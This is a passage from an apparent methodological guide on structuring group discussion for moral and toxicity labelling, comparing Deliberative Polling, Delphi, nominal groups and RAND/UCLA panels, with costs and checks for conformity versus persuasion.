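The Stanford platform works best with 8 to 15 people in a room. Gelauff and colleagues settled on this range after early pilots rather than a controlled comparison, and they think the ideal size probably varies with the culture and the topic.

Large groups make sense when organizers assign people at random. Suppose 20 percent of annotators hold a minority view about an item. A random group of three has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of including none of them, while a group of ten has an 11 percent chance. The chance of including at least two of them, so that nobody has to defend the view alone, is 10 percent for a group of three and 62 percent for a group of ten.

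A labelling project already has everyone's first private label, so it can choose a group in which each side has an ally instead of leaving this to chance. For example, it can invite two annotators who called the comment about the Catholic Church harmful and two who called it harmless. Small groups also save time. If everyone speaks for 45 seconds, one round takes three minutes with four people and nine with twelve. However, the vote of a panel balanced this way doesn't measure how common each view is, so nobody should report it as a survey result.

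Mixed groups may also have better discussions. In an experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues (*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 2026), groups with both supporters and opponents of a policy scored higher on discussion quality than groups in which nobody disagreed. Most of the one-sided groups discussed the same topic, public broadcasting, which may explain part of the difference.

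### Text or voice, speaking order and time

Friess and Eilders concluded in a 2015 review, cited by Gelauff and colleagues, that identifying participants makes online debate more rational and civil but may discourage some people from taking part. The review covered online debate in general, where rudeness is probably a bigger problem than it is among paid annotators. For moral labels, a text chat under pseudonyms is a reasonable default. It hides seniority, lets people paste in the relevant clause of a policy, and leaves a record of their reasons. Slow typists and people writing in a second language are at a disadvantage, so a project that recruits many of them may do better with voice.

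On the Stanford platform, people click a button to join a visible queue and then have 45 seconds to speak. Anyone can interrupt for 15 seconds, for example to report a sound problem. The designers also tried a queue that shared turns slightly more equally, but the visible queue did better in early tests because people could see how it worked.

A queue still lets the quickest person speak first, and the first label a group hears can start a cascade. Annotators should therefore speak in random order in the first round and give their reasons without announcing their labels. They can use a queue after that.

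Most Stanford sessions last an hour and cover three to six topics. Instructions take about 5 minutes, and writing questions for a panel of experts takes another 15, which leaves 7 to 13 minutes per topic. In a room of ten, that is 40 to 80 seconds per person. Li and colleagues gave each group of three people 10 minutes to discuss one policy, or more than three minutes per person. Neither team tested different lengths, so a project should test its time limit on a few items. If annotators are still raising new reasons when time runs out, the limit is too short.

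### Facilitation and briefing

Moderators of Deliberative Polls may not give opinions, ask for a show of hands, add outside information or correct false statements. These rules keep moderators from steering participants, and most of them suit labelling too. But a labelling facilitator should correct mistakes about what the policy says. If an annotator claims that the policy bans all insults to religion and nobody checks, the group may spend ten minutes applying a rule that doesn't exist. The facilitator can quote the relevant clause and let the group decide how it applies.

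Software can do some of a moderator's work. The Stanford platform sends a private prompt to anyone who has not spoken for about three minutes, and some prompts mention an argument the group has neglected. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people in Finland to meet in person, to meet by video with a human moderator, or to use automated moderation. Gelauff and colleagues report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three conditions. This suggests that automating moderation has little effect on how much opinions about drug policy and fuel taxes shift, but it doesn't show that software can recognize when annotators have misread a policy.

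The Stanford platform automatically flags potentially abusive speech, using a word filter and a toxicity score. This could cause trouble because annotators have to quote abusive comments to discuss them, and the platform would often flag those quotes.

Participants in Deliberative Polls also receive briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. An annotator's briefing can be a single page with the item, any context it lacks, the relevant part of the policy and the best reasons for each label. These reasons can come from the first private labels. Someone from each side should check the page, because a weak summary of one position would bias the discussion.

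Groups may still miss an argument that no member thinks of. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomized experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which a bot joined some ten-minute group discussions. The bot asked whether the group had considered a particular argument and briefly explained it. Groups with the bot covered a wider range of arguments, even when they knew it was an AI. The researchers had prepared the explanations beforehand, and a labelling project should do the same so it can check them for bias.

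### Group verdicts, open disputes and pay

If a project requires a unanimous label, one stubborn annotator in a group of four can delay the decision, or the other three can keep pressing until that person gives in. Under majority rule, the larger side can stop listening once it has enough votes.

Deliberative Polls avoid both problems by not asking for a group verdict. This is also the best choice for most labelling projects. A project that needs a considered group verdict can collect the final private labels and then hold a vote.

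People may converge even when the group doesn't have to reach a verdict. Li and colleagues didn't ask their groups to agree, but the gap between the most extreme members still narrowed. In groups whose only preparation was a factual introduction, the gap fell by an average of 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Some of that drop may be ordinary instability in people's answers.

Annotators also need to be allowed to leave an item unresolved, and the project must keep those items. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, groups that agreed on a rating were more likely to have moved towards the midpoint than groups that did not. A project that discards unresolved items would therefore over-represent cases in which annotators became more moderate.

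Paying per item can undermine all of this. If each annotator gets $5 per discussed item, a group that agrees after 5 minutes earns $60 an hour per person, while a group that argues for 20 minutes earns $15. Even without a bonus for agreement, annotators will soon notice that disagreeing lowers their hourly pay. The project should instead pay for the whole scheduled session, and a group that agrees early can spend the remaining time looking for reasons against its label.

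Bonuses for participation carry a different risk, because annotators may repeat themselves to earn them, and repeating an opinion can make people slightly more extreme. Li and colleagues paid $2 extra to the quarter of participants who sent the most messages in each condition. Their bonus didn't reward agreement, and they didn't tell participants how they measured engagement, but some participants might have guessed the rule.

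### Does Deliberative Polling prevent polarization?

The political scientist James Fishkin designed Deliberative Polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. Organizers first survey a random sample of citizens. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Finally, they answer the survey again in private.

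The best-known example is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend in 2019. They discussed 47 policy proposals, and Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of them. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* reports significant short-term depolarization on 20 of those 26, meaning that the two parties' average positions moved closer together.

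PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that participants in deliberative discussions eventually went back to their old views, although they were more likely to engage in civic life in the long run. A final private label that an annotator gives minutes after a discussion may be just as temporary.

Researchers have also pooled data from 21 Deliberative Polls to see how opinions changed within the small groups. They counted each group's discussion of each issue as one case, for a total of 2,601. The group's average moved further from the midpoint in 45 percent of cases. Overall, averages moved towards the midpoint by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and opinions within groups became only slightly more alike.

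Critics point to group polarization, which *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* calls a striking and neglected regularity that raises serious questions about deliberation. One of its examples is juries that set punitive damages. The disagreement is partly about which groups to study. A jury has to reach a verdict, and the Colorado experiment grouped people by political outlook. Deliberative Polls mix people at random and don't ask for a verdict, so their results don't contradict the critics' examples.

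The pooled results show that political discussion doesn't always polarize groups. They don't show which feature of the polls accounts for this, because the polls combine random samples, groups with mixed opinions, balanced briefings, trained moderators and private questionnaires. Other experiments most strongly support mixed opinions as the explanation. The nearly even split between outward and inward movements is weaker evidence of careful deliberation than it looks, because people changing their answers at random would also produce a nearly even split.

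"Prevents polarization" is also too strong a claim when individual labels matter. If 45 percent of groups become more extreme, about 90 of 200 discussed items will end up with a more extreme average. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out across a survey, but a platform's decision to remove someone's comment depends on the label for that comment alone.

The effect of discussion also depends on the type of issue. *DeliberationBench* (2026) says that Deliberative Polling can depolarize views on complex policy matters, as opposed to symbolic issues tied to people's identities. Whether a chatbot should discuss medication doses resembles a policy question, but an insult to the Catholic Church is much closer to people's identities, so annotators may be less willing to change their views about it.

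### Seven minutes with a chatbot

Li and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and MIT, tested whether people discuss policies better if they first examine their own views. In October 2026 they reported results from 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The topics were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, and federal funding for public broadcasters.

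Everyone read a short factual introduction and stated an opinion. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities.

- One set of participants talked with a chatbot that asked about their main reason, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might argue. Its instructions told it not to persuade, praise or criticize.
- Another set answered the same questions in writing, with no chatbot.
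- The control group watched an unrelated video.

The three members of each group had all done the same activity. They discussed the policy for ten minutes in an anonymous text chat and gave their opinions again before and after the chat.

Li and colleagues measured the quality of the discussion with the Discourse Quality Index, a scoring system first developed for parliamentary debates. Their version has seven parts: engagement, how well a speaker justifies a claim, the content of the justification, respect for groups of people, respect for others' demands, respect for counterarguments, and effort to build consensus. A language model scored every relevant message on each part and added up the scores. The group's score was the average of its messages' totals.

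Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. A difference of 0.31 means about 62 percent of the chatbot groups did better than the median control group. Written reflection had no detectable benefit over the video.

The benefit came from the 303 groups with both supporters and opponents, where the advantage over the control condition was 0.38 standard deviations. In the 88 one-sided groups, quality was similar in all three conditions, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in so few groups. The chatbot had asked people to imagine an opponent's reasons, which is more useful if they are about to meet an opponent.

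The same language model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the messages, so participants may have picked up a style of argument from the chatbot that the model then rated highly. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of a second model and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found good agreement. This makes the concern less serious, but scoring by people who didn't know which groups had used the chatbot would be a better test.

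Chatbot users also revised their opinions earlier. During the seven minutes, 30 percent of them changed their answer on the seven-point scale, compared with 23 percent of those who wrote and 17 percent of those who watched the video. The control group then changed more during the discussion. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on average.

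A project that uses such a chatbot should therefore collect the first private label before the reflection and another just after it. Otherwise it will attribute changes that began with the chatbot to the discussion, or miss them. The 17 percent is also informative, because an unrelated video gave those people no reason to change their minds.

None of this shows that a chatbot would improve moral labels. The experiment measured how people talked about public policy, and they could score well without reaching the right conclusion. One annotator could argue that the comment about the Church is harmful and another that it is harmless, and both could score well for acknowledging the other side. The better discussions also didn't detectably increase opinion change or alter its direction. More thoughtful conversations might still help a policy team by producing clearer reasons, but someone would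 have to test that.

Such a test is fairly easy to set up. Li and colleagues ran their experiment on Deliberate Lab, a platform for live discussions among people, AI systems or both. According to *Deliberate Lab* (2025), researchers used it for many kinds of experiment during a year-long public deployment, often without custom engineering. A labelling project could use the chatbot before a random half of its sessions, then ask people who don't know which sessions used it to judge the reasons.

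### A 25-minute session for one disputed item

Suppose the project wants to apply its policy to the comment about the Church, which nine annotators have already labelled independently. A facilitator invites two who called it harmful and two who called it harmless to a text chat, where they use pseudonyms.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Everyone reads the comment, the post it answered, the relevant clause of the policy and the best reasons for each label. |
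| 4–8 | Each annotator gives one reason, in random order, without stating a label. |
| 8–18 | The group discusses the comment freely. The facilitator corrects mistakes about the policy, invites quiet members to contribute and raises any reason from the briefing that nobody has mentioned. |
| 18–20 | The facilitator lists the reasons and open questions, and the annotators correct the list. |
| 20–23 | Each annotator privately gives a final label and explains why it changed or stayed the same. |
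| 23–25 | Each annotator privately says whether the group could resolve the dispute and what information or rule is missing. |

The plan leaves out the chatbot because nobody has shown that it improves labels. Seven minutes with it would add about $9 at the rates below.

| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Four annotators | 25 minutes each at $20 an hour | $33.33 |
| Facilitator | 50 minutes, including preparation and notes, at $40 an hour | $33.33 |
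| One standby annotator | Flat payment | $10.00 |
| Total | | $76.67 |

These figures are illustrative and exclude software and recruitment. Li and colleagues also paid $20 an hour, and offered $10 to anyone they couldn't place in a group within 15 minutes. The standby is worth paying for because people drop out. In that experiment, about 6 percent of those who reached the group stage didn't end up in a group that finished.

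For the same $77, the project could buy about 230 independent labels at one minute each. If it wants to know how many people find the comment harmful, it should buy the labels. The discussion is the better purchase if the annotators disagree about what the policy means, because the policy team couldn't work out which clause to rewrite from 230 more labels.

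## Delphi compared with free discussion

Delphi shields annotators from one another, while free discussion lets them ask questions. Researchers have compared the two since the 1960s, mostly by asking groups factual questions and measuring the error in their answers. Delphi groups have been slightly more accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker than usually reported. Most moral labels can't be used for this kind of comparison because nobody can measure their error.

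### The tallies

In 1999, Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments to date in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi did better than "statistical groups", whose members never interact and whose answers the researcher averages, in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary interacting groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods.

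The evidence that Delphi beats free discussion is weaker than the evidence that it beats averaging. If the methods were equally good, Delphi would by luck win at least five of six decided studies against free discussion about 11 percent of the time, and at least 12 of 14 against averaging less than 1 percent of the time.

Even the 12 studies that favored Delphi support it less strongly than their number suggests. Rowe's 2001 chapter shows that only five of them reported significant gains over the rounds, and two of the five may have used the same data. In another five, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that wasn't significant. In the remaining two, it did better only under certain conditions.

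Delphi's score against interacting groups also combines results from different tasks. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) excluded two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, and the score fell to three to one. Chance alone would produce at least three wins in four comparisons 31 percent of the time.

### What the early experiments measured

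Dalkey compared the methods in 1968. Ten graduate students worked in two groups of five on 20 factual questions. Each group answered half of the questions through four anonymous rounds and the other half through a structured discussion aimed at consensus. The anonymous median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the consensus on 7, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

In a second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then talked in groups of two or three and answered a final time in private. The anonymous feedback made the overall median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. The discussion that followed made it more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight. Dalkey concluded that discussion tends to make group estimates worse, but in this experiment it made almost no net difference.

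The most lopsided result comes from a study by Campbell, which Dalkey describes. Groups of graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Some groups used Delphi, and the others used any method they liked, including discussion. The Delphi forecasts were better on 13 indices and worse on two. The groups then met to discuss a few of the indices. Discussion worsened the Delphi groups' forecasts in seven of nine cases and improved the other groups' forecasts in six of nine. This may be just because the Delphi groups' forecasts were more accurate to begin with.

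### Four methods on the same ten questions

Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000, given that it was 4.1 percent in 1900. The most accurate groups earned a bonus, except in the prediction markets. There, members bought and sold shares in the possible answers, and the best traders in each group earned the bonus.

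| Method | What counted as the group's answer | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Median of the private estimates in the second round | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Median of the private estimates after a discussion | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Last trading price | 7.07 |
| Free discussion, face to face | The estimate the group agreed on | 7.21 |

Delphi's average error was 1.6 points, or 22 percent, below that of free discussion. The differences among the four methods weren't statistically significant, though a test with only 11 groups per method could easily fail to detect a gap of this size. On individual questions, Delphi was significantly better than free discussion twice and never significantly worse. It was also the only method that was significantly better than a plain average of the members' first estimates.

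Members of the nominal groups also talked face to face, but they wrote down private estimates before and after the discussion, and nobody had to accept a shared answer. Their results were about four fifths of the way from those of free discussion to those of Delphi. If the difference between free discussion and Delphi is real, private answers may matter more than whether people talk.

Students rated the nominal groups best on most measures, including cooperation and satisfaction, and generally rated free discussion above Delphi. But Delphi members had the most confidence in their group's answers, even though they also reported the most disagreement. Members of free-discussion groups had the least confidence, and felt less free to take part than Delphi members did. How much annotators enjoy a session is therefore a poor guide to how much they trust the labels it produces.

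### Students, almanacs and cut-down versions of Delphi

Critics object that most of these experiments used students, who have little reason to resist the group's median when they know nothing about the question. Rowe cites a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow in which panels of computing corporation staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Likewise, a panel unfamiliar with a particular slur might settle on a wrong reading of it, even if the facilitator runs the rounds well.

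Almanac questions are also often criticized as a test of Delphi, because people usually want Delphi for matters nobody can look up. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tested Delphi on 40 short-range predictions with eight groups of about 20 people. It worked at least as well as it had on almanac questions. All eight groups used Delphi, though, so the experiment can't show how free discussion would have done. Brockhoff compared the two methods in 1975, and Rowe reports that Delphi was more accurate than free discussion on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts. The forecasts may have been harder. Still, if the better method can differ between two kinds of factual question, we can't safely use either result to predict what happens with moral questions.

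A third objection is that laboratories often test a simplified Delphi in which members see a mean or median but no reasons. Rowe argues that this version is too unrepresentative to judge Delphi by. In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three versions of the second round, in which forecasters saw other people's reasons, saw only averages, or saw nothing new. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but their accuracy improved most. The question isn't settled, because Dalkey had earlier found that reasons didn't help. Still, the 1996 result fits the advice to send annotators reasons before numbers.

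The meetings in these experiments were simplified too. Graefe and Armstrong's students had no bosses in the room, and the authors expect free discussion to do worse when there is a hierarchy or when a task involves values and emotions. Rowe suggests, however, that colleagues who know one another's strengths may be able to judge whose opinion deserves more weight. That advantage probably matters less for moral labels, because annotators seldom have a record of right and wrong answers to judge a colleague by.

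### Methods that combine private answers with talk

Several methods keep the private answers of Delphi but let people discuss them. The simplest, estimate-talk-estimate, has four steps.

1. Each member answers alone.
2. The group discusses the answers.
3. Each member answers again alone.
4. The facilitator combines the final answers, for example by taking the median.

The 25-minute session on the comment about the Catholic Church follows this pattern, except that annotators exchange reasons without first announcing their labels. In forecasting research, "nominal group technique" is usually another name for estimate-talk-estimate. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes the somewhat different classic version, in which members write down ideas in silence, take turns presenting them, clarify them together, and then vote by ranking them.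 This version suits a policy team that needs a new rule about insults to religious institutions, because the group both produces and judges the options.

Studies comparing Delphi with nominal groups suggest that neither method is clearly better. Rowe lists two that favoured nominal groups, three that found no notable difference and one that favoured Delphi. A project can therefore choose between them on practical grounds, such as whether all annotators can be online at the same time.

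In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert looks into the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. The facilitator shows everyone the estimates without names, and the experts discuss what might explain the differences. They then revise their estimates in private, and the facilitator averages them. A wide range shows that an expert is unsure, as it did when annotators gave ranges for toxic comments.

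Medical panels use the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method to decide when a treatment's benefits outweigh its risks. This task is closer to moral labelling than estimating a fact such as Australia's population is, because the panel has to weigh outcomes as well as predict them.

1. A panel, often of nine people, reads a summary of the research.
2. Each member privately rates a list of cases from 1 (inappropriate) to 9 (appropriate).
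3. The panel meets. Each member sees the spread of ratings and their own rating, and a moderator leads a discussion of the differences.
4. Each member privately rates the cases again, with no obligation to agree.
5. The median places each case in the bottom, middle or top third of the scale, but a case on which the panel disagrees counts as uncertain whatever its median.

A common definition of disagreement for a panel of nine, the RAND/UCLA rule, requires at least three ratings in the bottom third of the scale and at least three in the top third. If nine annotators rate a comment's harmfulness on a nine-point scale as 1, 2, 2, 5, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8, which many projects would record as severe harm. The rule would mark the comment as disputed because three ratings are in the bottom third and five are in the top third. A labelling project could use this rule without holding a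 meeting.

Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, ran a controlled experiment on this kind of panel to study how design features and social cues affected disagreement within groups. They had 177 general practitioners and mental health professionals, in 16 groups, rate how appropriate treatments were. Labelling projects could also measure disagreement within groups.

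### Hybrids in software, AI safety and toxicity

Some "Delphi" studies include a discussion. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes that experts grade companies' safety policies in a survey, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. Unless the workshop also hides names, the experts lose their anonymity halfway through, and the procedure becomes a form of estimate-talk-estimate.

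Arvan and colleagues avoided this by having their five engineers hold the third-round discussion anonymously on a web forum, where the moderator asked for clarification without commenting on anyone's judgment. The engineers agreed on 13 of 28 comparisons between pieces of code after the first round, 17 after the second and 21 after the discussion. No comparison panel did a third round without discussion, so the last increase may have come from looking at the code again.

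The toxicity labels in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) come from another hybrid. Annotators first labelled speech samples alone. Each then privately reviewed the majority label for every sample and flagged any they disagreed with. Finally, they met to discuss the flagged samples and any on which they had all disagreed, beginning with the objector's reasons. They could record "No consensus" if they still disagreed, or "Cannot say" if they agreed that nobody could tell whether the sample was toxic.

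Keeping those two answers separate preserves the distinction between disagreement and ambiguity, which most labelling schemes blur. The private review is the weak point because an outvoted annotator has to object to the majority to get a discussion. If that person is too tired or unsure to object, the majority label stands. A project can fix this by automatically sending every split vote above a set size to discussion.

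### Comparing methods without an answer key

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned annotators to Delphi or free discussion and compared the moral, toxicity or safety labels they produced. Some similar projects used discussion but don't describe a Delphi group for comparison. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes repeated rounds of labelling and discussion on qualities such as moral outrage and respect, and Chen and Zhang had annotators discuss toxic comments to write guidelines.

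An experiment comparing Delphi with free discussion on moral labels will need a standard other than accuracy. One option is repeatability, meaning whether new panels using the same method reach similar labels. Free discussion may not be very repeatable, because the result can depend on who speaks first. Dalkey drew artificial groups at random from his students' answers and found that the correlation between two groups' medians rose steadily as group size increased from three to 11. Discussion groups of three, which are common in annotation research, may therefore be too small to give repeatable results by any method. Dalkey and Rourke found high correlations between Delphi groups on broad values, but had no discussion groups for comparison. Repeatability is also a flawed standard, because a method that pulls every panel to the midpoint would score very well.

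The number of relevant reasons a method brings out matters most when a project wants to improve its policy. A 1974 study by Van de Ven and Delbecq is better evidence on this than the almanac experiments, because its groups had to generate ideas. According to Rowe, Delphi did better than ordinary groups in that study, and nominal groups did better than Delphi. People may think of more ideas when they work alone first, and talking may then help them explain those ideas.

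A method should also keep minority positions on record. Rizvi's annotators labelled possibly anti-autistic sentences individually in three rounds, then as a group. In the third round, half of them marked some sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic, but the group labelled those same sentences explicitly anti-autistic. They also felt less confident as a group about calling a sentence "not ableist", and chose "unrelated" instead. The study had no comparison group, and some annotators may have had good reasons to change their minds, but the group labels omit a view that half of them had held. Delphi, or any hybrid that ends with private labels, would have recorded that view if they still held it in private.

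Delphi costs less than free discussion, mainly because nobody has to meet. The live session for the comment about the Church cost about $77 with four annotators. If the same four each spent a total of ten minutes on three Delphi rounds, at $20 an hour, they would cost $13.33. Half an hour of a facilitator's time at $40 an hour would add $20, for a total of about $33. A panel of nine would cost $50, including the facilitator. These figures assume that annotators write short reasons and that few items need a fourth round. But Delphi takes longer, often days, because everyone has to wait for the slowest member.

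### Matching the method to the purpose

For policy labels, discussion is worth its drawbacks because members can ask "which clause do you mean?", and the written policy limits how far a confident member can lead the group astray. Considered verdicts have no written policy to limit that influence, so it makes sense to start with anonymous reasons and discuss only the disagreements that remain. A survey of opinion should use neither Delphi nor discussion.

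| Purpose of the labels | Method | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy application | Independent labels, then estimate-talk-estimate on disputed items | Annotators can question one another's readings and check them against the policy | The group adopts a senior member's reading without checking the clause |
| Population opinion | Independent labels only, with the full label distribution | Annotators who have heard a panel's arguments no longer represent people who haven't | The annotators differ from the population, and no amount of discussion would reveal it |
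| Considered verdict | Delphi rounds with reasons, then anonymous discussion of what remains, then final private labels and a vote if the project needs one answer | Everyone answers the other side's reasons before any majority or confident speaker can press them | Annotators converge because they are tired or outnumbered, and the result looks like persuasion |

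## Recording the labels and checking what discussion did to them

A dataset that holds only final labels can't show whether annotators persuaded one another, gave in or would have changed their answers anyway. *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a collection of 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety, illustrates the problem. Two annotators independently labelled every post and disagreed on 489 of them. One of the researchers then proposed a reference label for each post, and another checked it. On the disputed posts, the reference label matched one annotator 50.1 percent of the time, the other 33.5 percent and neither 16.4 percent. Nobody recorded the reasons, so the researchers could study how the labels changed but not why.

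The same review changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the annotators had agreed, which supports checking some undisputed items too. The researchers kept the first private labels, which provide their only measure of agreement between two independent annotators.

### What to store for each item

The table shows one annotator's record for the comment about the Catholic Church.

| Record | Example | What the project can't work out without it |
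|---|---|---|
| First private label and reason | Harmful, 8 out of 10, "contempt for something sacred" | Whether the annotator changed the label |
| Feedback shown | The facilitator's summary, word for word | Whether the annotator saw reasons, a vote count or a slanted summary |
| Group membership | Group 14, with each member's role and demographics | Which annotators could have influenced one another |
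| Transcript or written reasons | The chat, with the messages in order | What came just before the change |
| Group label | Harmless, by agreement | What the members would endorse together |
| Final private label and reason | Harmless, 4 out of 10, "it's aimed at the institution" | Whether the annotator accepted the group label in private |
| Delayed private relabel and reason | Harmful, 7 out of 10, two weeks later | Whether the change lasted |

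It is easy to forget to record which group each person was in, because group membership doesn't describe the item being labeled. Without that record, nobody can later calculate how much independent information the labels contain. Transcripts combined with demographics can identify people, so the project should replace names with codes and restrict access to the list that links the two.

### When to ask for the delayed relabel

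Psychologists use delayed private ratings to distinguish going along with a group from accepting its view. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 37 children rated the attractiveness of faces again a day after seeing their peers' ratings. Faces that peers had rated higher still got higher ratings, though the effect was only just significant (p = 0.046). Lower peer ratings had no detectable effect.

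One day after discussion is probably too soon to relabel. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* cites a finding that conformity in judgments of facial attractiveness lasts up to three days but not beyond seven. Relabelling the next day would therefore count some temporary changes as lasting. Two weeks is a reasonable default, although conformity may fade at a different rate for moral labels.

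How long a change lasts doesn't prove whether a good reason or group pressure caused it. In the experiment on perception, 90 minutes of training with biased social feedback shifted people's judgments for up to six weeks. An annotator may also go back to their old label because they forgot a good reason. To check for this, the project can wait until annotators have submitted the delayed relabel, then show them the reason they gave after the discussion and ask them to label the item again. If someone who had gone back to "harmful" now says "I'd forgotten about that clause", forgetting is the better explanation.

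### Five checks

| Check | Calculation | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Change in spread | Standard deviation within each group, before and after | Convergence |
| Change in distance from the midpoint | Distance between the group's average and the midpoint, before and after | Group polarization or depolarization |
| Changes towards the majority | Share of changed labels that moved to the label most of the group held first | Possible conformity |
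| Survival of minority labels | Share of outvoted annotators who keep their label, by demographic group | Discussion that silences some people more than others |
| Gap between group and private labels | Group label minus the average final private label | Compromise or compliance |

A smaller spread among labels is weak evidence of their quality. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes three language models that graded oral exams. After the models read one another's assessments, perfect agreement rose from 29 to 74 percent in one class, but each model's bias persisted in a weaker form.

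The share of changes towards the majority needs to be compared with a baseline, which should not be half. Suppose a group of three starts with two "harmless" labels and one "harmful", and each member is equally likely to switch. Only one of the three possible switches is towards the majority, so a third of the changes will go that way by chance. The true baseline is probably higher, because someone who gave an unusual label by mistake is more likely to correct it than someone who gave a common one.

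Survival rates are easy to over-interpret when few people are outvoted. If 8 of 10 outvoted white annotators keep their labels and 4 of 10 outvoted Black annotators do, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 17 percent of the time. Comparisons should also be between people who were equally outnumbered, because members of a small demographic group will more often lack an ally.

Comparing group labels with private labels would have revealed the temporary utilitarian shift in the first Munich experiment. But the two can also differ because members knowingly accepted a compromise, so researchers should ask them before concluding that they felt pressured.

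### Relabelling without contact

Attributing these changes to discussion requires a control arm, in which randomly chosen annotators relabel the same items at the same intervals without seeing anyone else's views. Some labels change even then, as they did in the control experiment by Navajas and colleagues.

A control arm can show which norm changed people's ratings. In *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods*, participants saw a norm favouring healthy food, a norm favouring unhealthy food, or no norm. Three days later, their average ratings of unhealthy food were 3.95, 4.81 and 4.60, respectively. Without the group that saw no norm, the researchers would have found a gap of 0.86 points but could not have told which norm caused it. Compared with that group, participants who saw the healthy norm rated unhealthy food 0.65 points lower and those who saw the unhealthy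 norm rated it 0.21 points higher, so most of the gap came from the healthy norm.

The effect of discussion on labels is the change among annotators who discussed an item minus the change in the control arm. Suppose 40 of 100 outvoted annotators have adopted the majority's label two weeks after a discussion, and 15 of 100 annotators in the control arm with the same initial label have made the same switch. Discussion then accounts for about 25 of the 40 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 13 to 37 points.

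A third group of annotators should write down their reasons and relabel alone, since writing a reason may itself improve an answer. Comparing their labels with the discussants' labels then shows what contact with other annotators adds. Annotators who discuss some items should not serve as controls for similar items, because they may apply what they heard to those items too.

### Two comments on which agreement rises

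In an invented data set, 40 groups of three discuss two comments. One contains a coded threat, and the other is the comment about the Church. The scale runs from 0 to 10, and the project counts anything above 5 as harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, every group has the same ratings. The control arm starts with the same ratings but has no discussion.

| Ratings | Coded threat | Comment about the Church |
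|---|---|---|
| First private labels | 2, 3, 8 | 2, 3, 8 |
| Group label | 7 | 3 |
| Final private labels, same day | 7, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Private relabels, two weeks later | 7, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 7 |
| Control arm, two weeks later | 2, 3, 7 | 2, 3, 7 |

Both comments look like successes on the day of the discussion. The standard deviation falls from 3.21 to 0.58 for the threat and to 1.00 for the comment about the Church, and in both cases all three members privately give the same label as the group. The other checks give different results for the two comments.

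| Check | Coded threat | Comment about the Church |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation two weeks later (control arm: 2.65) | 0.58 | 2.65 |
| Distance of the average from 5: first, same day, two weeks later | 0.67, 2.33, 2.33 | 0.67, 2.00, 1.00 |
| Same-day label changes that went towards the majority | 0 of 80 | 40 of 40 |
| "Harmful" labels from outvoted annotators: same day, two weeks later | 40 of 40, 40 of 40 | 0 of 40, 40 of 40 |
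| Gap between the group label and the average private label: same day, two weeks later | 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1.00 |

In every group that discussed the threat, two annotators switched from the majority's view to one colleague's, and they kept the new label for two weeks. Persuasion is the natural explanation, and staff can test it by reading the annotators' reasons. If the annotators write that a number in the comment is a known code for violence, staff can look it up.

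On the comment about the Church, the outvoted annotator gave in to the majority and later went back to "harmful". The relabels match the control arm's, so the discussion had no lasting effect on them. This pattern fits pressure better than persuasion, although the annotators' reasons might show that some of them forgot an argument. The same-day private labels would not have shown this pattern, because they match the group label.

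If 30 of the 40 outvoted annotators were Catholic, a project that kept only the group label would have deleted all their objections. In practice, some members of a group will be persuaded and others will go along without being persuaded, so the project has to report the share of label changes that last, over and above the control arm's rate, rather than a single verdict on whether discussion worked.

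### Would the group decide the same way again?

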